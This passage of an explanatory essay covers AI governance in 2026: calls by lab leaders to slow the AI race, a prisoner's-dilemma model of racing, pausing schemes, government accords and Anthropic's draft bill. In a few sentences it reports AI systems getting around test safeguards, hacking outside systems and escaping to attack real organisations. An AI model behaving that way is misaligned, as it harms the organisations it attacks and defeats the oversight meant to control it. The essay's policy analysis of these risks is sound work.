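The four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed Amodei. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

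In October NPR, the American public radio network, asked whether AI leaders could follow the example of geneticists who had slowed down for safety. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) described the obstacle as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. The table shows a simple version with two companies and invented numbers. Company A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

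| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both companies race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by slowing down together. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the AI companies see themselves in this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma.

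NPR's wording fits a slightly different and more hopeful situation. A company willing to slow down whenever everyone else does must prefer a shared slowdown to winning alone, perhaps because it fears what the winner would build. Changing each 4 in the table to a 2 represents this preference. A then does best by slowing down if B does, and by racing if B races. Each company mainly needs to be sure the other is slowing down, and embedded evaluators could provide much of that assurance.

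With the original numbers, assurance would not be enough, because each company would still be tempted to cheat. A fine of 2 points for racing would cut A's payoff for racing from 4 to 2 if B slows down, and from 1 to −1 if B also races. A would then do better by slowing down, whatever B does. This is a reason to want a law that penalizes racing, as well as inspections.

The biologists of 1974 had less to gain by racing, because their technique had no practical applications yet. AI companies have much more to gain. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. But these incentives do not determine everything. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing, and the company had paused some of its model development after the Hugging Face attack without waiting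 for its rivals.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when a model shows dangerous abilities. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the next, participating developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if one model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. One obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. Several companies that promised to hold back their products might break it even if their motive was safety, which helps explain why Amodei wanted government support for his second step.

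### Governments disagree about what to require

On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement signed by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. It cited AI systems' recent success in getting around test safeguards. The signatories called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days later the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations for regulation, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

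Some campaigners wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in ways to verify an agreement through computer hardware, and not to shield AI companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

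Brakel's request is closer to the 1974 moratorium than Amodei's plan is, because it specifies a type of research to restrict and a condition for lifting the restriction. But both the restriction and the condition would be hard to apply. Engineers already use AI to write most of the code at leading companies, so a rule would have to set a limit on automation. People could also disagree for years about whether the research had become safe, as they have about gain-of-function experiments.

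The United States took a different approach. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways
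- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The outside auditor and the board committee go further than the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles because a company can tell whether it has them. But the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is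 right, an internal team that finds problems is of limited use unless someone can make the executives act on its findings.

The government had been more willing to intervene earlier. An order that Trump signed in June set up a voluntary review of new frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That summer, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and government officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan writes that these interventions had few rules and little transparency. They show that a government can use an existing power to hold back a privately funded model, which it could not do through conditions on research grants. But companies that want to comply need to know the rules in advance, and biologists who apply to a biosafety committee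 usually know them.

Another government response came in November in France, where the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, useful and widely available.

### Anthropic's draft law

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

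Under the bill, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous. Biosafety rules mostly put the burden on the researcher, who must satisfy a committee before starting one of the riskier experiments. Speed is also a problem, as Amodei knew. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Courts are slow, and an agency that must gather evidence of an imminent catastrophe and then persuade a judge may not finish in time.

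In November Amodei published an outline of a possible law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, with whom Anthropic had already begun to work. The law would also include speed limits, meant to stop companies from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Speed limits would be new to this dispute, because biosafety rules limit which experiments people may do and where, but not how quickly a field may advance. To enforce a speed limit, a regulator would need an accepted measure of speed, and Anthropic and METR have already had trouble agreeing on whether research has doubled in speed.

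### Rivalry with China

The main argument against American companies slowing down is that Chinese companies would catch up. According to Axios, American developers and policymakers fear this particularly because China's freely downloadable models are already closing the gap. Amodei takes the fear seriously. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, he praised the White House for taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

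The combination may look less cooperative to China, since the United States would be asking a rival to accept limits while continuing to deny it technology. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic." The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also expresses doubt that democracies can solve the problem among themselves. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, governance has to reach beyond one group of allies, and a body with wider legitimacy should have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

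The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responds to people who want to wait for an international agreement by arguing that limits on American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American models. The less China relies on them, the more ground the United States would lose by slowing down alone. In the payoff table, fining only one of the two players leaves the other free to race.

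### The charge that Anthropic is racing

The companies did not visibly slow down that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day of the Paris Call. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave it a record score on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out about a week later. On 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis (November 2026) noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

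Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, because a company may have trained a model months before releasing it, and because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But Anthropic had just disclosed that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so its research was apparently speeding up while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace.

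On the day of Google's release, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused the company of having "two faces". The institute was promoting an open statement against Anthropic whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a cofounder of xAI and a cofounder of Hugging Face. Its evidence included:

- a leaked pitch to investors from 2023, which promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching"
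- Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its own code
- Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to abandon its promise to pause
- its refusal to support California's SB 1047 until legislators removed important provisions

This is good evidence that Anthropic is automating its research and expects to profit from it. It is weaker evidence that Amodei's warnings are insincere, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do what Anthropic has done and ask everyone to slow down while racing until they do. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, for instance by requiring competitors to adopt tests it already uses.

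A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. The rules the biologists wrote in 1975 were reasonable, even though they wrote them partly to protect themselves from harsher legislation. But Anthropic's interests are a reason not to let it write the law or decide when the law applies, and to judge its commitments by what it would lose if it broke them.

The medical historian Mark Honigsbaum asked in a September essay whether the warnings about AI might be overblown, like those about gain-of-function research. The comparison does not settle much, because scientists still disagree about how dangerous gain-of-function research is. AI developers also have a detailed record of their systems escaping and attacking real organisations, while virologists had no such record in 2011. But those attacks did little economic damage, and nobody has seen a swarm of agents take over the internet. Honigsbaum's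 question is reasonable to ask about Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months, because the attacks are only indirect evidence for it.

### Who still said it was too early

By late 2026, the clearest claim that AI law was premature came from the White House accord, which says turning its measures into laws or regulations may "eventually" make sense. Basu calls this wording vague. Trump's main objection to rules was that they would do more harm than good. On the day he signed the accord, he promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which suggests he saw little need for a law yet.

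The accord treats hacking by AI models and their possible use in biological attacks as risks that companies should already be controlling, which differs from Andrew Ng's position in 2015. Its signatories, at least, could no longer object that the danger was centuries away. They had agreed that precautions were due, but whether anyone should be able to enforce them remained in dispute.

In November, Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He no longer bases his case against a full pause on timing. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

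Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that sincere disagreement about pacing often depends on how fast people expect AI to advance without a slowdown. Someone who expects several more years of gradual progress can reasonably want to see whether the accord works before asking Congress for a law. Someone who shares Amodei's fear of a disaster within a year cannot wait that long, because Congress would probably need most of that year to pass one.
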